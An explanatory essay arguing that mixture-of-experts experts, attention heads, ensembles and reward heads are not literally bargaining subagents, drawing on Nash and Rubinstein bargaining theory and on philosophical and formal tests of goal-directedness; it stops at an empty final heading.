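# Why mixture-of-experts and multi-head architectures are not negotiating subagents

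## Experts, heads, ensembles and the idea of a subagent

Mixture-of-experts and multi-head architectures build a neural network from many small units that work side by side within each layer. Almost every large language model contains such units, and engineers have given them names from working life, such as experts, heads and gates. A subagent, by contrast, is a part of a larger agent that has its own goals and acts on them. Researchers who study agency have asked whether a mind's subagents reach decisions by bargaining with one another. Because the two vocabularies overlap, writers sometimes treat experts and heads as subagents and describe a network's arithmetic as competition, voting or negotiation.

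People describe four kinds of component as subagents. Attention heads and routed experts are parts of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Ensemble members are whole models whose predictions are combined. Reward heads are outputs of the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots.

### What the components do

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the network keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, known as the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. In the standard design, a later layer receives only the running total, with no record of which component added what.

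An attention head copies information between positions. It uses the vectors at the current and earlier positions to compute how relevant each earlier position is, then adds a weighted blend of information from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. In "Maria lost her keys", a head might copy information about "Maria" to the position of "her". Engineers run many heads in parallel so that one layer can look up several things at once. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026), an online catalog of model designs, includes a mid-sized coding model with 56 heads in each of its 52 layers, or about 2,900 heads.

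Routed experts are in the feed-forward network, the other half of a transformer layer, which processes each position separately. An ordinary "dense" model has one such network per layer, and every token passes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer has many, plus a router (called a gating network in older papers), a small learned function that scores the experts for each token and picks the few that will run. Each chosen expert takes in a vector and outputs another. The layer then adds a weighted sum of those outputs to the residual stream (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*).

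Developers use mixture-of-experts layers because a model can store a great deal in its experts while using only a small fraction of them on any one token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls this the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from the compute needed to run it. The design is now normal for large models. Of the 93 models in Raschka's gallery dated between January and late November 2026, 71 use mixture-of-experts layers, including every model with more than 33 billion parameters. The gallery consists mostly of models with published weights, so it is weaker evidence about closed ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers, more than 82,000 altogether, and runs 16 per layer for each token.

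An ensemble is several models trained on the same task. Each member receives the same input and returns a complete prediction, and a rule such as averaging or majority vote combines the predictions. Engineers use ensembles because the members' errors partly cancel, and because wide disagreement among them is a useful sign that the answer is unreliable. *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing, 2024) contrasts one kind of ensemble, which averages over the models that remain plausible given the data, with a mixture of experts, which learns specialists and relies on whichever suits each case.

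A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot to give responses that score well. A reward head is an output of such a model that scores a single quality, such as accuracy or safety. Developers use several heads when one overall score would hide too much, since a response can be accurate but unsafe. Separate scores also let them decide how much each quality should count.

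### One error for the whole network

Attention heads and routed experts get their abilities from the same training process. The process runs the network on a stretch of text and checks how much probability the network gave to the token that came next. It converts that probability into a single number, the loss, which for language models is normally the negative logarithm of the probability. If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11.

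The training algorithm then calculates how the loss would change if each adjustable number in the network moved slightly, and it shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A head in an early layer and an expert in a late one are both corrected using the same loss. No head has a separate score, and training doesn't reward an expert for being used often or for outperforming another expert.

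ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Experts* that switching from a dense model to a mixture of experts changes the architecture but not the training objective, which is why the design suits any task a dense transformer can handle. Developers often add a term to the loss that spreads tokens more evenly across the experts, but that term is also a single quantity computed for the layer. ElKady and colleagues also warn against assuming that someone installs a "code expert" or a "reasoning expert" in advance. The experts acquire any specialties they have during training.

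Ensemble members and reward heads are more independent of one another than experts or attention heads are. Developers usually train each ensemble member separately, with its own loss on the common task, and a reward head learns from labels for its particular quality. This makes them better candidates for having interests of their own, though a separate training signal still falls far short of a goal.

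### Subagents

The best-known modern account of a mind made of parts is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. Minsky called the parts "agents". Each is a simple process that does no thinking by itself, and intelligence comes from the way they are connected. In one example, a child plays with blocks. An agent called Builder stacks them, another called Wrecker knocks them down, and both work under a third called Play. If Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict too long, Play loses control of the child's behavior, and a rival such as hunger takes over.

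Minsky's agents conflict a lot but negotiate little. They don't have to settle a conflict by agreement, and often they lose control because of it. An attention head might count as an agent in this thin sense, since it is a simple process that contributes to something more intelligent than itself, but theories of internal bargaining require much more of a part.

In 2025, Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had left OpenAI, described a subagent more fully as a roughly self-consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger agent. A strict standard of consistency yields small subagents, perhaps only someone's beliefs and desires about a single object, while a loose one yields subagents as large as a whole ideology. This definition picks out subagents by their content, so they need not match the components of a model's architecture. A single cluster could in principle be spread over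 thousands of heads and experts.

The interest in bargaining comes from a gap in the usual theory of rational choice, which starts with an agent that already has one set of beliefs and one scale of preferences, and does little to explain how such an agent comes to exist. People are plainly not that unified internally. The same person wants to finish a thesis and to spend the week at the beach. If parts with different goals could strike a deal, and the deal held, the whole would behave like one agent with settled priorities, and the bargain would explain the unity. Ngo tries to build a theory on this idea, proposing more broadly that agents in general are coalitions of cooperating and competing subagents.

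Bargaining between components would also make a practical difference. The terms of a bargain depend on what each party could get without it. A party may gain by misstating what it wants, and may try to get out of the deal when circumstances change. None of this follows when a fixed rule adds up numbers, so someone who mistakes a weighted sum for a bargain will expect threats, bluffs and broken agreements where there is nobody to make them. People could also make the opposite mistake and overlook real subagents in a system because its diagram shows only one network.

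### How the two ideas get mixed up

Sometimes the confusion is only loose wording. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should build AI systems out of many deliberately limited agents instead of a single all-purpose one. They say that the efficiency benefits of multi-agent systems are becoming clear, and cite as evidence "design patterns such as Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) models" and A2A, a protocol that lets separate AI agents coordinate.

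The paper's own definitions help show why the two examples differ. Hyland and colleagues define an agent as a process that selects and takes actions in pursuit of goals. The multi-agent systems they are concerned with have components with partially independent states, objectives, capabilities or permissions. Two programs that exchange messages over A2A can easily fit that description. A routed expert may have a capability that its neighbors lack, but it is hard to say what goal it pursues apart from the one the whole network is trained on. Later in the paper, they are more careful and place the savings from mixture-of-experts "at the parameter level", separate from the gains from orchestrating tools and agents. Their case for limited agents does not depend on the earlier sentence.

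*Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game* (Chakrabarti and Balachundar, 2026) calls attention "internally multiagent" and models each head as a strategic agent. A head's strategy is what it has learned to represent, and its payoff is its contribution to reducing the loss. Heads often duplicate each other's work, and when several make the same mistake, the errors compound. The paper treats both problems as harms that one head imposes on the rest, and adds terms to the training loss that penalize them. Across six benchmarks for hallucination (confident false output), this method improved scores by about 8% on average and left the model's general knowledge almost unchanged.

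The analogy was fruitful, but that does not make it literally true. In the formal definition, each head's private cost is a fixed share of the network's one prediction error, plus a penalty on the size of the head's own weights. Even if one head's share is 2% and another's is 5%, a better prediction benefits both. Chakrabarti and Balachundar also prove that the private costs combine into a single function, which levels off exactly where no head could do better through a small change of its own. The mathematics is the same whether one describes the result as a game among heads or as a network reducing one total. The game description is useful for suggesting what to penalize, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the heads are players.

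*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) proposes a method that uses bargaining theory to merge the experts in a layer. The paper's hypothesis is that experts engage in "mixed games", partly cooperative and partly competitive. To decide how the merged expert should change, the method uses John Nash's 1950 solution for dividing the gains from an agreement. Nash's solution needs a fallback, which is what the players get if they fail to agree, and here the fallback is to leave the merged expert unchanged. This may well be a sensible way to balance several directions of change, but an algorithm does the balancing on the engineers' instructions, and no expert makes an offer or could turn one down.

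Much of the confusion comes from individual words. "Expert" suggests someone with knowledge and a professional opinion, but a model in Raschka's gallery, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 128 "identity experts" per layer, each of which returns exactly the vector it receives. "Gate" suggests a gatekeeper, and an ensemble is sometimes called a committee, which suggests deliberation. ElKady and colleagues write that routing tokens well and spreading them evenly are in direct competition, meaning that improving one tends to worsen the other. They also describe a method, Expert Choice, in which each expert "selects" a fixed number of tokens. *GEM (2026)*, a system for tracking what a user wants over a conversation, uses "voting" to direct each turn to one of two expert models. The vote is a calculation based on the topics under discussion and each model's accuracy.

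Engineers who know these systems are rarely misled by their own shorthand, and some make the distinction explicit. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) describes mixture-of-experts as related to the society-of-mind approach but distinct from it. In a society of mind, as that paper uses the term, designers give each module a set function and the modules communicate in ordinary language. Experts acquire their specialties in training and exchange vectors. This contrast is helpful, but bargaining depends more on whether modules want anything than on how they communicate. Programs that exchange only numbers could still haggle over a price, which modules that converse in perfect English couldn't do if they wanted nothing.

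So we can't tell whether a part negotiates from its name or the medium it communicates in. What would have to be true of a part for it to literally negotiate?

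## What a bargaining model requires of its players

Economists who model negotiation mathematically have to state their assumptions. John Nash published the most influential model in 1950, and Ariel Rubinstein published another in 1982 that describes the haggling step by step. Both assume players who want different things, but they differ on what else the players need.

### Nash's bargaining problem

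Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. A buyer and a seller are in this position when several prices would suit both. Neither can affect the other without the other's consent, so either can block a deal. Nash asked how much each should expect to gain.

In the model, each player has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the player likes more. The utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability, so a coin toss between outcomes worth 2 and 4 is worth 3. There is also a set of outcomes the players could agree on, including gambles, and a fallback if they don't agree. Nash assumed that the players are highly rational, equally good at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes.

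Nash then set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. The players shouldn't settle on one outcome if another would be better for both. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they should gain equally. If they would choose some outcome from a large set, they should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying all of one player's numbers by ten shouldn't change the outcome they choose.

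Only one rule meets all these conditions. The players choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities for the outcome, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities for the fallback.

The proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product of gains and rescales the utilities so that each player gains exactly 1 there. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a gamble mixing a little of it with the first outcome would have a product above 1. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set bounded by the line on which the gains add up to 2. In that set, the players must choose the point where each gains 1, since it is the only point with equal gains that can't be improved on for both players. By the condition about smaller sets, they must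 also choose it from the original set.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine objects between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. One person's units of utility aren't comparable with another's, so these numbers don't mean that Bill got the better deal.

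Nash's formula leaves out the negotiation itself. A person or a computer can calculate the largest product from a table of utilities, so engineers can use Nash's solution to merge experts that never bargain with one another.

### Offers and refusals

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains how Rubinstein's model fills in the missing process. Two players have a dollar to divide. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer after a delay. They can go on like this forever, but a dollar in the next round is worth only δ₁ dollars now to player 1 and δ₂ dollars to player 2. The best proposal offers the other player exactly what refusing would be worth. So if player 1 keeps x when proposing and player 2 keeps y when proposing, then 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, which gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If both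 players value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents, player 1 proposes to keep about 53 cents and player 2 accepts the other 47. If player 2 is less patient and values it at 80 cents, player 1 keeps about 71. In both cases the players agree immediately, on terms that depend on what would happen if one of them refused.

Nothing binds these players to their earlier offers or threats. A player can announce that an offer is final, but the other can ignore this unless carrying out the threat would be in the first player's interest. Even so, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the loss from each refusal becomes negligible, provided that the modeler chooses the fallback correctly. This gives the product formula a basis in how people might actually haggle.

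The prediction is much weaker for larger groups. In an example by the economist Avner Shaked, three players take turns proposing a split, and all three must consent. If each values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more, any split can be the outcome, depending on what the players expect of one another. Even if the hundreds of routed experts in a layer of Kimi K3 were players, this model alone would not predict what they would agree on.

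### The fallback test

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agency, give an example in which they are the subagents. They have to share one pizza. Both like sausage best, but the restaurant has run out of it.

| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
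| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If they can't agree, they get cheese, so the fallback is 0 for both. Pepperoni has the highest product, and no lottery between pizzas improves on it.

Now suppose that if the talks fail, David will get a dinner worth 1.5 to him, while John will still get cheese. Pepperoni now gives David a gain of 0.5 and John a gain of 3, for a product of 1.5, and anchovy has the same product. An even lottery between the two is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, so the gains are 1 and 2 and the product is 2, the highest of any lottery. Neither player's taste in pizza has changed, but John's expected utility has dropped from 3 to 2 because David has less to lose if the talks fail.

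A fixed weighted sum does not include a player's fallback. With equal weights, pepperoni wins by 5 to 4 whether or not David has a dinner waiting, and it keeps winning until David's weight passes two-thirds of the total.

This suggests a test of whether the parts of a system are bargaining. The tester changes what one part would get without an agreement, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the joint outcome moves in that part's favor. The test doesn't depend on choosing Nash's formula over its rivals. According to *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), the best-known solutions all give a higher payoff to a player whose fallback improves while the others' stay the same.

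Distinguishing a bargain from a weighted sum requires changing the fallback, because a single outcome can fit both. If John and David toss a coin between pepperoni and anchovy, a weighted sum in which David counts twice as much as John could explain it. Pepperoni and anchovy then tie at 7, so a coin toss scores as well as any other choice. For any Nash bargain, there are weights under which it scores at least as high as every other option. Those weights depend on the fallback, though, while a fixed sum keeps the same weights when the fallback changes.

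The test can miss real bargaining. The change may be too small, since David's fallback has to rise above 0.5 before the outcome changes from pepperoni. The tester may also have changed the wrong thing, such as an outside option instead of the fallback. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) distinguishes the two, defining an outside option as a deal the bargainer could leave to take elsewhere. It argues that this option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually take it. In the experiment, this prediction did well against the usual practice of treating the outside option as the fallback.

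The pizza example shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose David and John would both get nothing while they argued, but David could leave at any time for a dinner worth 1.5 to him. A pepperoni pizza is worth 2 to David, so John could ignore a threat to leave. If the dinner were worth 2.2, John would have to match it, for instance with a lottery that gave a 20% chance of anchovy. But if 2.2 were David's fallback in Nash's sense, the chance of anchovy would be 85%.

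A system can also pass the test without any bargaining. The formula for merging experts includes a fallback, so engineers could change the merged expert by changing the fallback, even though no expert can refuse anything. Passing is therefore evidence of bargaining only if the part itself can turn down a deal. And if nobody can say what a part would get without an agreement, it isn't clear what it would mean for that part to bargain.

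### Votes and teams

A vote, unlike a bargain, doesn't require the losers' consent. Suppose a third friend who loves anchovy joins John and David, and they decide by majority. Anchovy beats pepperoni, and John has to accept it, whatever his alternatives are. Voters can bargain before the count, for example by trading support on one issue for support on another. An ensemble that takes a majority vote of its members' predictions counts the votes, but its members don't trade support beforehand.

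A team is even less like a bargain. In the economic theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed, the members make different decisions and may know different things, but Radner (2018) specifies that they have common interests and beliefs. For example, two search parties looking for the same lost hiker have to decide who goes where and what is worth reporting by radio. They could easily get these decisions wrong, but neither could gain by misleading the other or by holding out for a better area to search. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that the difficulty and cost of passing on information are what limit such a team.

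It is easy to prove that players with identical utilities have nothing to bargain over:

- If both players have the utility function u, the outcome with the highest u is the best one for each of them.
- Neither then has a reason to refuse it or to ask for another, whatever the fallback is.

The same is true if one player's utility is a fixed positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973) applied this idea to pay. If every employee gets a salary plus a fixed share of the organization's profit, each does best by making the decisions that are best for the organization, as long as the others do so too. The size of the share doesn't change which decision is best. But this kind of pay doesn't single out poor performers, because everyone shares the cost of one person's mistake. The attention heads in Chakrabarti and Balachundar's game have utilities of the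 same form, apart from the penalty on each head's own weights.

Groves also described a company that isn't a team by default, because each division keeps its own profit. The head office makes a decision that affects all the divisions, based on what their managers report, so a manager may gain by lying. Groves's solution was a pay scheme under which managers do best by reporting honestly, even though the head office can't check their reports. If the managers had shared a single payoff from the start, they would have had no reason to lie.

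The proof covers only players who share the same interests and also agree on how likely each plan is to work. Two search parties might both want only to find a lost hiker, but still disagree about where to look after sharing all their evidence. They would then rank the same plans differently and could strike a deal, such as searching the ridge today and the valley tomorrow.

### Contracts between subagents

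Wentworth and Lorell used a pizza example to argue that subagents who can make contracts will tend to merge into a single agent. In their setup, John and David already have a pizza and get a few random offers to swap it for another. Either can veto a swap. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, and both would happily swap mushroom for pepperoni.

No single utility function describes what this pair does. If a missing preference meant a tie, mushroom would tie with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni, so mushroom would tie with pepperoni. But they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. In an earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth took such missing preferences as a reason to model some systems as committees. The later post argues that the committee is wasting opportunities.

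The remedy is a contract signed before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto the change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the change from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these changes turn mushroom into pepperoni, which suits both. But one kind of offer may come up more often than the other. Suppose that on 20 nights out of 100 they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both always kept their promises, David's average utility would fall from 2.6 to 2.2.

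Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When the two sign, a random draw decides whether David's promise takes effect, with a one-in-four chance in this case. On average, the pair gain 20 nights of anchovy and give up 20, so the total stays at 80. The only net change is that 20 nights of mushroom become pepperoni, and each player's average rises by 0.2. Whatever the result of the draw, a single utility function can now describe how the pair choose.

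The argument shows that some contract benefits both John and David, but it doesn't settle the terms. In more complicated cases there may be many such contracts, and, as Wentworth and Lorell put it, "all we have left is a bargaining problem". They also point out that John and David need the same expectations about future offers. Otherwise, there may be no probabilities that appeal to both, although the two might be able to make up the difference with bets or insurance.

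The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that the argument assumes a short-sighted veto rule. John turns down anchovy because it is worse than mushroom, without considering that he and David might later swap it for something else. Thornley proposed a different rule: never follow a series of swaps if another available series would end with something at least as good for both players and better for one. A pair who knew that pepperoni was coming would accept anchovy to get it. They would need no contract, and they could still have no settled preference between mushroom and anchovy in other situations. A short-sighted pair would miss the pepperoni, but they would have no reason to sign a contract either, because they wouldn't know what they had missed.

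Wentworth replied that real agents often don't know which offers are coming, and Thornley answered that they can apply the rule to probabilities instead. I think Thornley is right that subagents with foresight needn't merge to avoid this kind of waste.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger in a case they raise themselves, where a designer, evolution, or a training process shapes short-sighted subagents in advance. But in that case, whatever shapes the subagents sets the terms of the contract, and the subagents don't negotiate them.

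### The five conditions

Taken together, these models give five conditions that a part of a system has to meet before it can literally bargain.

Each player needs a separate payoff, a quantity that can rise for that player while it falls for another and that shapes what the player does. Both Nash's model and Rubinstein's require this. David and John have separate payoffs because switching from pepperoni to anchovy is good for one and bad for the other. We can usually assume that people have interests of their own, but this is much harder to establish for a component of a machine.

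The players' interests must also conflict but leave room for both to gain. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described the theory as one for people whose interests are neither completely opposed nor completely coincident. People whose interests coincide are a team, and no deal could help both players when their interests are completely opposed, as in chess. Rubinstein's players want opposite things when they divide the dollar, but both lose if they never divide it.

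A player has leverage if its refusal affects the other players. In Nash's model, a refusal leaves both players with the fallback, and in Rubinstein's, it imposes a delay. If the rest of a system can work just as well without a part's consent, the other parts have no reason to offer it anything.

What the part does must depend on the other players, including what they are likely to do next. Rubinstein's model requires this because a player decides whether to accept an offer by considering what the other would do after a refusal. Nash's formula requires only the utilities and the fallback, so someone can apply it to things that don't respond to each other. The result may be a sensible compromise, but it is a prediction about bargaining only if there are players who would reach it themselves.

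Finally, bargaining requires players to keep their agreements. Nash assumed in 1953 that the players could enforce whatever they agreed on. Rubinstein's players don't need binding promises while they haggle, but the model assumes that they carry out a split once they accept it. This may be the hardest condition to meet within a single mind. The part of someone that wants to finish a thesis might concede a week at the beach in return for a month of hard work afterward. After that week, the part that wanted the beach has already had its share and may have no reason to let the work begin.

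## When a component has a goal or payoff of its own

A separate payoff is the hardest of the five conditions to check in a machine, because people can describe almost anything as having a goal. They could say a falling stone wants to reach the ground. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests of when such a description is justified. It helps to try each test on a thermostat, a chess program, and a single routed expert copied out of its model and run alone.

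### Predicting behavior from goals

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what a system will do. One is to apply the laws of physics. Another is to assume that the system works as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. In his view, reliably predicting a system's behavior this way in a wide range of situations is enough for the system to have beliefs and desires.

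A chess program can be treated as having a goal, because assuming that it is trying to win helps an opponent predict its moves. Most positions allow many legal moves, but by Dennett's estimate only about half a dozen are worth considering, so the opponent can ignore the rest. Dennett noted in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program itself.

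The test is useful only if it excludes some things. Dennett imagined saying that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone could already predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

A thermostat barely counts as having a goal. "It wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts its behavior, but so does "it turns on the heater below 20 degrees". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that a goal belongs in an explanation when it unifies behaviors that no single mechanism would. One mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, whereas an animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different cues, and the food is what these behaviors have in common.

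Dennett argued that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it would work is a matter of fact. On this view, goals are not just a matter of convenience, even though a better engineer has less need of them. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict Wall Street atom by atom. They would still miss something if they didn't see that a broker could have ordered the same shares with different words and finger movements, and that the market would have reacted in the same way.

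### Putting numbers on the comparison

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate whether a system's behavior is better explained as that of a "device" or an "agent." A device follows a rule that gives its response to each situation. An agent has a goal and takes the action that serves it best, with occasional mistakes. The calculation starts at even odds and shifts them toward whichever explanation makes the observed behavior more probable.

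In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 250 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took an inefficient route, using 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

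Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the two descriptions of it are about equally simple. Their game-playing example is the policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can pick strong moves without looking ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. The network is only one component of AlphaGo, so this test allows part of a system to be an agent.

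Instead of a choice between two labels, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* for how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, an observer who assumes that it wants cheese but errs 20% of the time predicts it with an average log probability of −0.50. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

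By the same arithmetic, a thermostat that always chose correctly between on and off would also score 0.69 per decision, and a chess program that always found the one best move among 30 would score 3.4. The thermostat gets the maximum score for two options here because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random behavior, and a thermostat does not act randomly. It gets only even odds from Orseau and colleagues because they compare the goal with a simple mechanism, which also describes a thermostat.

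The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small grid world with a cliff, enlarging the goal from one square to three lowered the score for the best possible behavior from 37.8 to 16.8. More routes led to the larger goal, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the system was aiming for anything.

### Adapting to different consequences

All these methods use only a system's actual behavior, so lucky coincidences can produce wrong results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock works as well as one chosen for the job, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently.

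The main example is another mouse, this time on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that goes right gets it 70% of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose 75% of the time, going left gives it the 70% chance instead. If the mouse has enough practice to learn about the change and switches to going left, it is an agent by this definition.

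A thermostat alone fails the test for agency because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep turning the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Training would have produced different behavior in a different environment, but the finished system, with its weights frozen, generally won't adapt.

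Whether a chess program passes this test depends on how it chooses moves. Suppose knights start to move like bishops. A program that reads the rules from a file and searches ahead would plan with the new moves as soon as someone edited the file. A network that learned good moves in training and doesn't search would keep playing as if nothing had changed until someone retrained it. So AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues treat as a strong candidate for agency, would probably fail the test on its own.

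### The expert on its own

An expert removed from its model still maps one vector to another. Anyone with its weights can calculate the output exactly, and it is hard to think of a goal that would make the prediction easier. Dennett's design stance suits an expert much better than talk of goals. Under that stance, one divides a system into parts and assumes that each will perform its function, as a radio engineer does with the resistors and transistors in a circuit, which have functions but no goals.

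In Dennett's discussion of the thermostat, the control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. If engineers gave it more ways to sense the room and more ways to act, it would suit fewer other jobs and respond more appropriately when its surroundings changed. An expert, like a key that fits only one lock, has only the first of these properties. It would be useless in most other models, because their vectors encode information differently, but it wouldn't adjust if someone put it in one.

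The obvious goal to try in Orseau and colleagues' comparison is reducing the model's loss. When the expert is on its own, there is no loss to reduce, so this goal predicts nothing. Putting the expert back in the model would help only a little, because many different vectors could lower the loss by the same amount and the goal doesn't determine which of them the expert will return. By contrast, the goal of winning at Go narrows a few hundred legal moves to a handful. The comparison would therefore probably classify the expert as a device, even though its weights make a very long description.

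An isolated expert could get the lowest or highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, depending on which outcome the tester chooses as the goal. They prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and an isolated expert affects nothing beyond its own output. But if the tester chooses that output as the goal, the expert gets the maximum score, because any fixed rule always produces the output it specifies. For the same reason, they warn against measuring a language model's goals by the text it writes.

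| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Isolated expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Barely passes | Passes | Fails |
| Orseau and colleagues | About even odds | Agent | Probably a device |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Maximum for two options | High | Zero, unless its own output is the goal |
| Kenton and colleagues | Fails without its designers | Passes if it searches with the current rules | Fails without its training |

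The expert does worst overall, but the last row could support treating it as part of an agent. Training would have given the expert different weights if the rest of the network had used its output differently. If a thermostat and its designers can together make up an agent, perhaps an expert and its training can too.

### Who does the adapting

Kenton and colleagues' method can also find how many agents a system contains by grouping decisions according to the utilities they serve. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is the negative squared error of that estimate.

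Suppose the critic values an action at 8 and the action brings a reward of 5. The actor's utility is 8 and the critic's is −9. If the critic corrects its estimate to 5, its own utility rises to 0 and the actor's falls to 5. Under this method, the actor and critic are two agents, and they have separate payoffs in the sense that bargaining requires. Part of a machine learning system can therefore meet the first condition, although these two are still far from negotiating because neither can offer the other anything.

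The method gives a different answer when the parts share a utility. In another example, a robot helps a person who has exactly the same goal, and the method merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider this a flaw, because a person and a robot are two agents even if they share a goal. But the merger doesn't matter for bargaining, since players with the same utility have nothing to bargain over. The method would also merge experts and attention heads that all learn from the shared loss, so the network and its training adapt as one unit, and no single expert has an adaptation of its own that could conflict with the others'.

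These counts depend on how the researcher describes the system, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If they describe the actor-critic system with fewer variables, their method finds only one agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general, because judging whether something is an agent requires first deciding where its boundary is, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. The boundary could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Even a fixed rule adapts in one sense, since it gives different outputs for different inputs. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behavior or from a system's internal states.

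If this is right, no test will prove that an expert isn't an agent under any description. But whether two parts have separate payoffs is a narrower question, which researchers can answer without settling what agency is. Once they have specified the parts and the process that shapes them, they can check whether that process ever strengthens one part for something that counts against the other, as it does in the actor-critic system.

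Recent studies of agency inside neural networks haven't shown that individual components have goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model on reaching goals in grid worlds. The model's internal states contained a rough map of its location and the goal's. Before the model reasoned about a move, these states also contained information about longer plans, and afterward they contained more about the next step. This is good evidence that a goal guides the model as a whole, although irrelevant goal-like objects sometimes drew it off course.

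*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is more directly relevant because it gives a mathematical way to treat a single network as a group of subagents with their own utilities. But the framework applies to the vast majority of networks in use, since it requires little more than a standard final layer that produces probabilities. Its applicability to a network is therefore not evidence that training gave the network's parts different payoffs.

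### Conflict between genes

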